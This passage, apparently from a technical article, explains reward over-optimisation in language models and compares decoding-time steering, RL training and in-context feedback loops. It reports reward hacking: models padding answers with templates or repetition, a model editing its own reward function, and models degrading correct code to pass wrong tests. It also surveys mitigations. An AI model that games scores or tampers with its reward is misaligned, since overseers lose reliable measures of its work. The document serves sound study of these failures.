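Developers can also use a score to train the language model itself through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, or weights) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The trained model then tends to produce such responses without any reward terms during decoding. Either method can exploit the same errors in a score, but they differ in how much they change the model's output and in whether the effect lasts once the score is removed.

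### The same target

Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the trained model π from moving far from the base model p. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the trade-off that the tilting rule solves, applied to complete texts instead of single tokens. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) both prove, the best possible result of training is exponential tilting with a weight of 1/β, which is also the target of reward-guided decoding.

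In the harbour example, perfect training with β = 1/3 would have the same effect as decoding with a weight of 3. It would also give "piano" the same unwanted boost, because the error is in the reward. In practice, neither training nor token-level decoding matches the target distribution exactly, but both shift probability towards texts that the reward overrates.

### Two curves for the same proxy

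*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports how the true reward changes under both approaches. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or the reinforcement learning method PPO.

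With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change in true reward:

- **Best-of-n:** d × (a − b × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, a describes the early gain and b the loss that eventually outweighs it. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
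|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Whole gain lost at d = | a/b | exp(a/b) |

Best-of-n therefore loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at 2.72 times the distance of its peak. Although this multiple is smaller for best-of-n, reaching it takes a far larger increase in effort. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. With 1,000 samples, the true reward is still at 95% of its peak, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a run that continues for 2.72 times as long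 as it takes to reach the peak loses everything it gained.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the true reward against the proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same true gain, but its true reward later reached a higher peak. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward.

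A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. In these experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also compared starting models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

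The researchers attribute the eventual decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. A new reward model trained on the current responses might correct such errors. Under the formula, if the same distance is covered in k stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward increases by b × d × ln k. This assumes that the constants stay the same across stages, which the researchers didn't test.

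### Later tests of the curves

Some training methods, such as DPO, learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they over-optimise too. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality but don't show which formula describes it.

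Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the proxy's training data matters. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that the gain over the base model can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. More optimisation stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm, and more data helps very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of ln M by only 40%.

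To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They then used each proxy to choose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, through either best-of-n or exponential tilting. With both methods, the highest true reward closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M itself fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root, where 1 is a perfect fit).

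Tilting only reweighted the base model's responses, so the experiment compares the two targets but doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters. The theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls, because its proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. When the average score from such a proxy rises, the average true reward can't fall. Real proxies, however, make errors that their training data could have corrected.

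### A training run that went too far

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the true and proxy rewards during rubric-based training, a recent method. For each prompt, a rubric lists criteria for a good response, and a language model checks which ones the response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

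The training judge was GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. For the largest model's medical answers, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By the end of the run, the gap between the judges' scores had widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

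Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Such templates satisfy criteria like "well-organized" on almost any prompt, just as a list of coffee drinks satisfied the relevance reward. A stronger language model is still an imperfect judge of quality. A fixed bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that grew as the writing changed could, so the visible templates are important evidence that the answers really got worse.

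The researchers' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so a template no longer earns its reward every time. The same reduced rubric applies to all responses to a prompt, which keeps the comparison fair. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores barely changed, and scores still fell afterward, but more slowly. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-copy of a missing criterion can keep rewarding the same template.

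### What remains after the reward is gone

Setting a decoder's reward weight to zero restores the base model exactly. A trained model has no equivalent setting, although developers can return to an earlier saved version. In the medical run, the best version came from around step 240, but developers could not have identified it from the training judge's score.

Decoding can still have lasting effects if developers later train a model on the selected texts. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4o mini improve its outputs through repeated feedback, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. This may have made the model more likely to learn ways of cheating the task than the standard form of this training would. In very rare cases, the model went on to edit its own reward function.

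Decoding and training also differ in how likely they are to find a rare text. The claim that decoding can reach only what the base model can already write needs qualifying, because a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so strictly speaking every text is possible both before and after training. An exploit that appears in one response in 10,000 stays rare under best-of-16, however often people use the system. But a training run that samples 16 responses to each of 5,000 prompts will produce it about eight times, and whenever it scores well, training can make it more likely. If its odds double 14 times, it will appear in more than 60% of responses.

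The limit on reach applies to best-of-n much more than to token-level steering. Suppose one text has a probability of one in a million and scores 1 point higher than every other text. Exact tilting at a weight of 20 would choose it more than 99% of the time. A decoder can reach such texts in practice, since the reward for rare words led a chatbot to produce gibberish that plain sampling would almost never write.

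Few studies directly compare how many exploits each approach finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that work by Liu and colleagues showed an advantage for reinforcement learning in finding loopholes over methods that leave the parameters alone. But the widely cited 25-fold gap from that work comes from one example about social media engagement, so it doesn't measure how much worse training is in general.

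The evidence that models carry exploits learned in training over to new tasks is also uneven. In the medical and science runs, exploits transferred to new questions and rubrics, but within the same fields. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which training on apparently harmless shortcuts led to deception and other misbehaviour in other settings. A decoder can also produce the same fault on many tasks if its scorer has the same weakness on all of them, but only while the scorer is running.

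### Parameters, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways of optimising a score: changing the model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that the system reuses. Revising a prompt lies between the other two, because it leaves the parameters unchanged but a bad instruction can affect every later answer. People can read the prompt and restore an older version, but its effects can be hard to foresee. In one case from Wahi's earlier work, a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

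To compare the methods exactly, Wahi constructed an example with just five possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Output c is the best. Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common output, a, which is worthless. Exponential tilting stands in for training, with a weight of up to 20. Best-of-n stands for selection, with up to 4,096 samples. For prompts, a single setting within fixed limits shifts probability towards one end of the list or the other. The base model's average true reward is 0.31. The next table combines Wahi's results with values recalculated from the published inputs:

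| Method | Proxy A, best setting | Proxy A, strongest setting | Proxy B, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt setting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

At full strength under proxy A, the prompt setting does best because its limits keep it from concentrating on output e. Under proxy B, those limits help little because the overrated output is already common, and tilting does slightly better. Best-of-8 gives the highest true reward in the table under proxy A, but drawing 87 or more samples gives a worse result than drawing one. Under proxy B, best-of-8 already returns output a almost every time, and its average true reward is 0.003.

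The example also shows why a limit on KL divergence can't guarantee safety. Best-of-8 under proxy A has a divergence of 1.11. Under proxy B, producing the worthless output every time requires a divergence of only 0.69, because the base model already produces it half the time. A limit loose enough to allow the best result with proxy A would also allow complete failure with proxy B.

Five outputs can't show how often real systems fail, and the single setting is a very rough model of a prompt. The strongest settings also aren't equally strong, so the table doesn't rank the methods in general. It does show that no ranking of the methods by danger always holds, since moving the proxy's error alone can change the order.

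Wahi also disagrees with Wang and colleagues, who argue that reward hacking inevitably results from reducing complex human goals to a simple score and optimising it. Wahi replies that a single number can sometimes rank outputs perfectly. Wahi's argument is stronger here because best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a proxy that is always 0.2 too high, for example, does no harm.

### When the model reads its own score

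In the methods described so far, a program applies the score, and the score is not part of the language model's input. In-context reward hacking arises when the score, or other feedback, is included in the text the model reads. The model writes something, receives feedback, and revises its work, perhaps many times. Its parameters stay the same, and the decoder may add no reward terms. Two 2024 studies, one by Alexander Pan and colleagues and one by Jane Pan and colleagues, showed that such feedback loops can lead to reward hacking.

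A model might, for example, repeatedly rewrite a tweet to get more engagement, which can make the tweet more toxic as a side effect. *LCO* (2026) tests a remedy with several GPT, Qwen and Llama models and measures how much the tweets' toxicity grows. It also covers agents that revise their actions, where a mistake could leak private data or lose money.

*COBALT* (2026) studies programming tasks in which some of the tests are wrong. If a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, a model that has written a correct program sees the test fail and may change the program to pass it. Even recent models did this in a considerable number of cases. The models couldn't edit the tests, so they could pass a wrong test only by making the program worse. Training with deliberately incorrect feedback reduced some of this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

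Switching off a decoder's rewards has no effect on this kind of hacking, because the pressure comes from feedback in the conversation. Removing or correcting that feedback would help. The word "hacking" also fits better here than for beam search, since the model can use the feedback to work out what raises its score.

### Reward shaping in its original sense

In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn a task faster. The agent may instead learn to collect the extra rewards without doing the task. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist earned points for moving towards a goal but lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

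Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the reward

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to each step, where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, moving 1 km closer earns 1 point and moving 1 km away costs 1 point. A full circle then earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best. Any other added reward may change it, unless one knows more about the task.

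For a decoder, the state is the text so far. A repetition penalty can change which text is best, even though it looks like a difference in potential if Φ is minus the number of repeats, since each new repeat lowers Φ by 1. The theorem also requires all finished texts to end at the same potential, so that the added rewards sum to the same total for every text. With a repetition penalty, a text with three repeats ends up 3 points lower than a text with none.

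Suppose the harbour sentence continues in the same way, and with the same probability, after "harbour" and after "pier". Without a penalty, "harbour" ranks first, with a log-probability of −0.35 against −1.35 for "pier". A penalty of 3 points lowers "harbour" to −3.35, so "pier" ranks first. To meet the theorem's condition, the decoder would have to add the 3 points back at the end, which would put "harbour" first again. A repetition penalty that is fully added back could still influence a search that looks only a few words ahead, but it couldn't change which text scores highest.

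The usual repetition penalty is meant to break this condition. People add it because the base model's most probable text is often a loop, and they want the decoder to choose a different text. But the theorem then no longer rules out bad side effects, so "reward-shaped decoding" lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping despite the similar name.

### Repetition penalties as training rewards

Developers also penalise repetition during training, sometimes to correct problems caused by another reward. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve mathematics problems. When they used a simple reward for correct answers, the model's reasoning grew until it exceeded the 16,000 tokens available, and accuracy collapsed.

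They replaced this reward with one that also depends on length. Correct answers always score higher than wrong ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones score higher, to save computation. Among wrong answers, longer ones score higher, to encourage the model to keep trying on hard problems. An answer that reaches the length limit gets a separate penalty. The new reward made length and accuracy more stable.

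With enough training, however, the model began to fill its reasoning on hard problems with repetition. If a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores −0.9 and one of 10,000 tokens scores −0.2, a model that can't solve the problem gains 0.7 points by adding 9,000 tokens of any kind, and repeating a passage is easier than finding a new approach. The model also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers had counted as a rough sign that it was trying another approach.

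Yeo and colleagues reduced the problem with a penalty on repeated n-grams. It worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole answer. This makes sense because a penalty on the whole answer also counts against its useful steps and doesn't show which part to change.

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that models exploited rewards for longer responses. The researchers also used a related reward that counts the reasoning actions in a solution, and they capped the count to limit such hacking. Once a model reaches the cap, it has no incentive to add more actions, but until then, empty actions may still earn points.

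A repetition penalty has one advantage in training over the same penalty in a decoder, because the model is also rewarded for the correct answer. It can therefore learn that some repetition, such as reusing a variable's name, is worth the penalty. A decoder's penalty usually can't depend on the final answer. But a penalty on repeated n-grams misses reworded repetition in both settings, and a model that learned to pad its working that way in training would keep doing so afterwards.

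## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

A model trained on a bad reward keeps the behavior it learned, but developers can fix a decoder by changing how it searches or what it scores. They can restrict the candidates, discount suspiciously high scores, combine several scorers or redesign the reward. Each fix removes only some errors, and most need trusted labels or extra computation.

### Restricting the candidates and capping the reward

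The safeguard that takes the least computation is a plausibility cut-off, which removes tokens with too low a probability under the base model before any reward is applied. ARGS, for example, scores only the 10 most probable tokens. Another possible rule keeps a token only if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. A different safeguard caps the reward, so that no token can gain more than a fixed number of points.

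Suppose the harbour sentence belongs to a summary of an article that never mentions a pier, so "pier" would be a fluent mistake. Add a fourth token, the gibberish fragment "sya", with a probability of one in 100,000. A reward for rare words, multiplied by its weight, adds 0 points to "harbour", 3 to "pier" and "piano", and 15 to "sya":

| Token | Base model | Reward, no safeguard | Reward with cut-off | Reward capped at 3 points |
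|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 70.5% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| pier | 25.9% | 13.3% | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| piano | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 10.7% |
| sya | 0.001% | 83.2% | 0% | 0.003% |

Both safeguards get rid of the gibberish, but they also make the false "pier" much more likely, because most of the probability that "sya" loses goes to "pier".

A cut-off relative to the top token can also disable a repetition penalty during a loop, when the penalty is most needed. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.95 and the cut-off is a tenth of that, no other token can reach 0.095, so the repeated token is the only candidate left. Keeping a fixed number of tokens avoids this, but takes longer if a reward model has to score each one. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reports that scoring 20 tokens per step instead of 10 raised the average response time of ARGS from 29.5 to 54.7 seconds,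 while the average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.20.

The same paper tested caps on each token's reward. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 prompts under ARGS, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with unsteered ones. Without a cap, higher reward weights raised the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, whereas Khanov and colleagues had seen the reward itself fall at high weights. A cap of 5 or 2 lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher weights. With the cap at 2, the researchers saw no reward hacking even at those weights.

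They also prove that if every reward lies between 0 and B, the KL divergence from the base model is at most w × B × T, where w is the weight and T is the maximum number of tokens. This bound is weak because, with a weight of 1 and a cap of 2, it allows a divergence of 256 over 128 tokens, while best-of-1,000 has a divergence of about 6. The bound also requires a lower limit on the reward, which a simple cap doesn't set.

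Capping the reward needs no extra computation, but it gives all responses above the cap the same score. On a collection of Reddit questions, capping raised the average reward of ARGS only slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. With controlled decoding, it lowered the average from 3.10 to 2.96, close to the unsteered model's 2.95.

### Why rare responses are the risky ones

A cap limits every high score in the same way, but pessimistic methods discount a score more when there is less evidence for it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why rare responses need the largest discount. They measure a reward model's accuracy by its squared error, averaged over the base model's responses, so errors on responses that the base model rarely writes have little effect on the average.

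Suppose the best answer to a question has a probability of 1%, and the reward model's average squared error is 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. The model could be wrong by a full point about the best answer and right about every other answer, since 0.01 × 1² = 0.01.

Huang and colleagues capture this with a number for coverage. For an ideal way of answering, q*, the number C is the average of q*(y)/p(y) over the responses y that q* produces. If q* always gives the best answer, C is one divided by that answer's probability under the base model, or 100 in this example. A small C means good coverage. They prove that for every selection method there is a true reward and a reward model with the given error for which the method falls short of the ideal by at least

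¼ × √(C × average squared error),

provided that C is at least 16. Here the shortfall is ¼ × √(100 × 0.01) = 0.25. Drawing more samples can't remove it, but a better reward model or a better base model can reduce it.

Best-of-n can do as well as any method, but only with the right n and under a stricter definition of coverage, based on the largest ratio q*(y)/p(y) instead of the average. If n is too large, it over-optimises. Huang and colleagues therefore propose InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the base model. This divergence equals the steered model's own coverage number, the average of q(y)/p(y), minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalises responses that are rare under the base model far less. If the steered model always returns a response to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000, the KL divergence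 is 9.2 and the χ² divergence is 9,999.

Under a χ² penalty, the factor by which steering multiplies a response's probability grows linearly with its reward rather than exponentially. Suppose 99% of responses score 1 and 1% score 3. Exponential tilting at a weight of 4 picks a high-scoring response 97% of the time, while a χ² penalty that matches it for small shifts picks one only 9% of the time. This prevents most of the damage if the high scores are mistakes, but gives up most of the benefit if they are deserved.

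InferenceTimePessimism applies the penalty without retraining. It draws samples from the base model and accepts or rejects them so that the accepted ones follow the desired distribution. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy didn't fall, and the proxy reward stopped rising beyond a certain n.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

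Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to each response separately. Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states for responses that the base model wrote to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts familiar kinds of response well and unusual ones badly, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a response is. From n samples, the decoder returns the one with the highest

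score = reward − λ × prediction error.

The researchers drew up to 512 responses per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Besides GSM8K, they used harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a collection of difficult tasks outside mathematics (BIG-Bench Hard), without retraining the small network. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

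| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but the paper overstates the result. It describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, although the combined score ends 1.5 points below its peak. It also reports improvements of 4.2% and 15.5%, which are relative. The 4.2% corresponds to a difference of 3.3 percentage points between the two methods' peaks. The 15.5% compares caution's peak with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512, where the gap between the methods is 9.6 points.

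The penalty alone did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two tests, so much of the benefit comes from choosing familiar-looking responses. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, mixed up two people's amounts of laundry and left out the required final line. The combined score ranked it 996th, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to that omission. Preferring the usual format helps in a mathematics test, but it could penalise good, original responses in creative writing.

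Caution is also weak against mistakes the base model makes often. If many of the model's responses contain the same error, the small network learns to predict them well and the penalty stays low. A more powerful network was worse at detecting unusual responses because it predicted those well too. Accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% and 80.2% with the full-size versions, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the smaller ones.

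Training the small network requires questions but no labels. During selection, each response needs two extra passes through a network, which can run in parallel and take about as much compute as evaluating the reward model. Choosing λ is harder without labels, because comparing the accuracy of different settings requires the correct answers. On GSM8K at n = 512, λ = 0.2 left accuracy at 72.5%, while λ = 0.8 raised it to 81.0%.

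### Are the earlier safeguards too conservative?

Yu and colleagues call the χ² method "overly conservative in practice". They say it penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them, and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They also expect the limit on KL divergence in Khalaf and colleagues' methods to add little, because best-of-n already stays close to the base model unless n grows exponentially.

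The criticism is partly fair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the best measure of a reward model's mistakes, and that their bounds may therefore be conservative. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups.

But choosing n well requires true scores. Without them, it is easy to draw too many samples, and a method that doesn't decline as n grows may then be worth some lost accuracy. The χ² method still requires some tuning to find a suitable penalty strength.

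The guarantee for the χ² method holds for the worst possible errors of a given average size, while the proof for caution assumes that the learned reward is wrong only about unusual features of a response, the kind of error that caution detects. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the reward model failed more broadly, the combined score fell 7.5 points between its peak and n = 512. The main comparison in the caution paper doesn't include the χ² method, so it can't show which would do better on the same responses.

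### Several scorers instead of one

An older remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for instance by averaging them. According to Yu and colleagues, Coste and colleagues proposed such ensembles in 2023 to reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found later that year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models but keeps those they share.

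*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for the effect when there are two possible answers and the scores follow bell curves. The accuracy of m equally good scorers is

Φ(√(m / (σ² × (1 + η × (m − 1))))),

where η is the correlation between their scores, σ is the spread of each score relative to its average lead for the right answer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Four independent scorers reach 98%, but with a correlation of 0.5 they reach only 90%, and no number of additional scorers gets past 92%. Every scorer also has to run on every response. Yu and colleagues consider ensembles impractical because good reward models are expensive to train, so organisations typically train only one per field.

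SLOP, short for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", gives each scorer its own weight and learns the weights from a small set of trusted answers. With one base model and one proxy, the probability of a response becomes proportional to

p(y)^α × exp(β × r(y)).

The exponent α works like temperature, and higher values favour the base model's most probable responses. The method follows the proxy when the weight β is positive, ignores it when β is zero and inverts it when β is negative. During calibration, a program samples responses to the trusted questions and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward of the responses it would select.

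The researchers tested this with multiple-choice science questions about pictures. They built artificial proxies that favoured the right answer at a chosen rate, calibrated α and β on 200 questions, and measured accuracy on 4,041 others. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63.4% of the questions correctly when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave the most probable one. A decoder that only follows the proxy is as accurate as the proxy, so following a proxy that is right 30% of the time would cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

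With calibrated weights, accuracy was generally higher than with either the model or the proxy alone. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the accuracy of guessing on these questions, calibration made β negative. A negative β helps because a proxy that is usually wrong is still informative. If it favours the wrong one of two options 90% of the time, choosing the other is right 90% of the time. HedgeTune corresponds to fixing α at 1 and keeping β at 0 or above, so it can ignore such a proxy but can't invert it.

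The artificial proxies made mistakes at a fixed rate, which a single weight can correct. A real reward model may rank most responses correctly and fail only near the top, as in the earlier example where the top 5% were worthless. A single weight can't correct that, because it would have to follow the proxy for most responses and invert it for the rest.

In a second test, four small language models rated answers to GSM8K problems by how probable they found them. The researchers used 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 for evaluation, and averaged the results over pools of 20 to 200 answers. The SLOP column shows the accuracy of the answer with the highest weighted score:

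| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Equal weights | Best variant of best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration clearly beat equal weights for the three weaker models. But a single answer from Phi-3.5 was right more often than the best answer selected from any other model's pool, so the base model's quality mattered more here than the selection method. Anyone who can run Phi-3.5 as a scorer would get better results by using it to write the answers.

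The weights stay fixed after calibration, so SLOP needs no further trusted answers during use. The shorter version of *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes that the weights need updating when the goal changes or the proxy fails in a different way, and it describes the experiments as a proof of concept.

### Choosing a reward that anticipates the model's response

SLOP adjusts the proxy's weight, while *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* replaces the proxy with a different reward, chosen to account for the base model's tendencies. The paper treats this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's response. Here the first move is choosing the reward, and the response is the resulting exponential tilting.

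Suppose a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. With these values as rewards and a weight of 1, the model gives the neutral response only 23% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share of neutral responses rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69. Tripling the weight on the original rewards would have the same effect, because with two responses only the gap between the weighted rewards matters.

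With more responses, the best reward has a different shape. Let u(y) be the user's value for response y and q(y) its probability after steering. A small increase in the reward for y changes the average value at a rate of

w × q(y) × (u(y) − average value).

If rewards must lie between 0 and B, responses that are better than average should get B and those that are worse should get 0. The average depends on the rewards, so the program has to find a threshold that equals the average value that results from using it.

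Suppose three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 and base probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with a weight of 1. If the reward B is 1, the threshold is 0.88, and the two better responses get the reward. If B is 3, the threshold is 1.52, and only the best response gets it. The researchers mostly use a smoother version, because a tiny change in value near a hard threshold would switch the reward between 0 and B.

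They used learned reward models as the user's values and added the method to ARGS. These are the average rewards:

| Base model and prompts | Unsteered | ARGS | ARGS with shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, assistant dialogues | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit questions | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant dialogues | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3 8B, Reddit questions | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

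The gains over ARGS are small. In a separate test on the Reddit questions, adding random noise to the reward changed plain ARGS's score from 3.26 to 3.31, so differences of 0.05 may mean nothing. With controlled decoding, shaping raised Qwen's average reward from 3.09 to 3.23 in one comparison and from 3.10 to 3.37 in another. Controlled decoding didn't improve Llama's responses even before shaping, and the researchers left those settings out of the main comparison.

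On average, GPT-4 rated the responses with shaped rewards as better than or equal to those with the original rewards in 66.8% of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, it doesn't establish that the responses improved. If 40% of the comparisons were ties, for example, only 27% would be wins and 33% would be losses.

Scores from a reward model that wasn't used to steer the text are more informative. Shaping raised these scores from 3.20 to 3.40 for one pair of reward models and from −0.97 to −0.66 for another, but only from −4.58 to −4.52 for a third. The two models in the third pair agreed on the best of ten responses for only 19.7% of prompts. Improving text on one measure of quality may therefore improve it little on another.

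Shaping corrects for the base model's bias but not for errors in the reward model. If the reward model scores a response too highly, the response can exceed the threshold and receive the full reward. The upper limit only prevents it from receiving more than other responses above the threshold.

The added computation is negligible, at about 0.03 seconds for a response that takes ARGS 14 seconds. Tuning takes more effort. The researchers raised the reward weight until reward hacking or incoherent output began, then chose the best value below that point. This procedure requires a judge other than the reward model.

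### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Trusted labels | Extra computation | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility cut-off | None | None | Fluent mistakes |
| Capped reward | Some, to choose the cap | None | Mistakes with moderate rewards |
| χ² penalty | Some, to set its strength | Many samples | Common mistakes with high scores |
| Caution | Some, to set λ | Many samples and a small extra network | Familiar-looking mistakes |
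| Ensemble | Preference data for training | One pass per scorer | Mistakes that all scorers share |
| SLOP | 200 questions in each test | Many samples and one pass per scorer | Mistakes that vary between responses |
| Stackelberg shaping | Some, for tuning | Almost none | The reward model's own mistakes |

All of these methods work best with a good base model, because a selection rule can only return a good answer if one is among the samples. Cut-offs and caution depend on the base model even more, because they treat its usual behaviour as a sign of quality.

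Cut-offs and caps are the only safeguards with a record of use alongside hand-written repetition and relevance terms. Frustratingly Simple Decoding chose each token from six candidates and FECS from four, and the Lempel-Ziv penalty has a built-in upper limit. These limits were fixed parts of larger methods, so the results don't isolate their effect. Capping the relevance reward for each word wouldn't have reliably prevented the chatbot's list of coffee drinks. With a cap of 3 points per word, adding another drink would still raise the score whenever the model gave it a probability above 5%. A cap on the total relevance reward for a reply would stop the list from growing.

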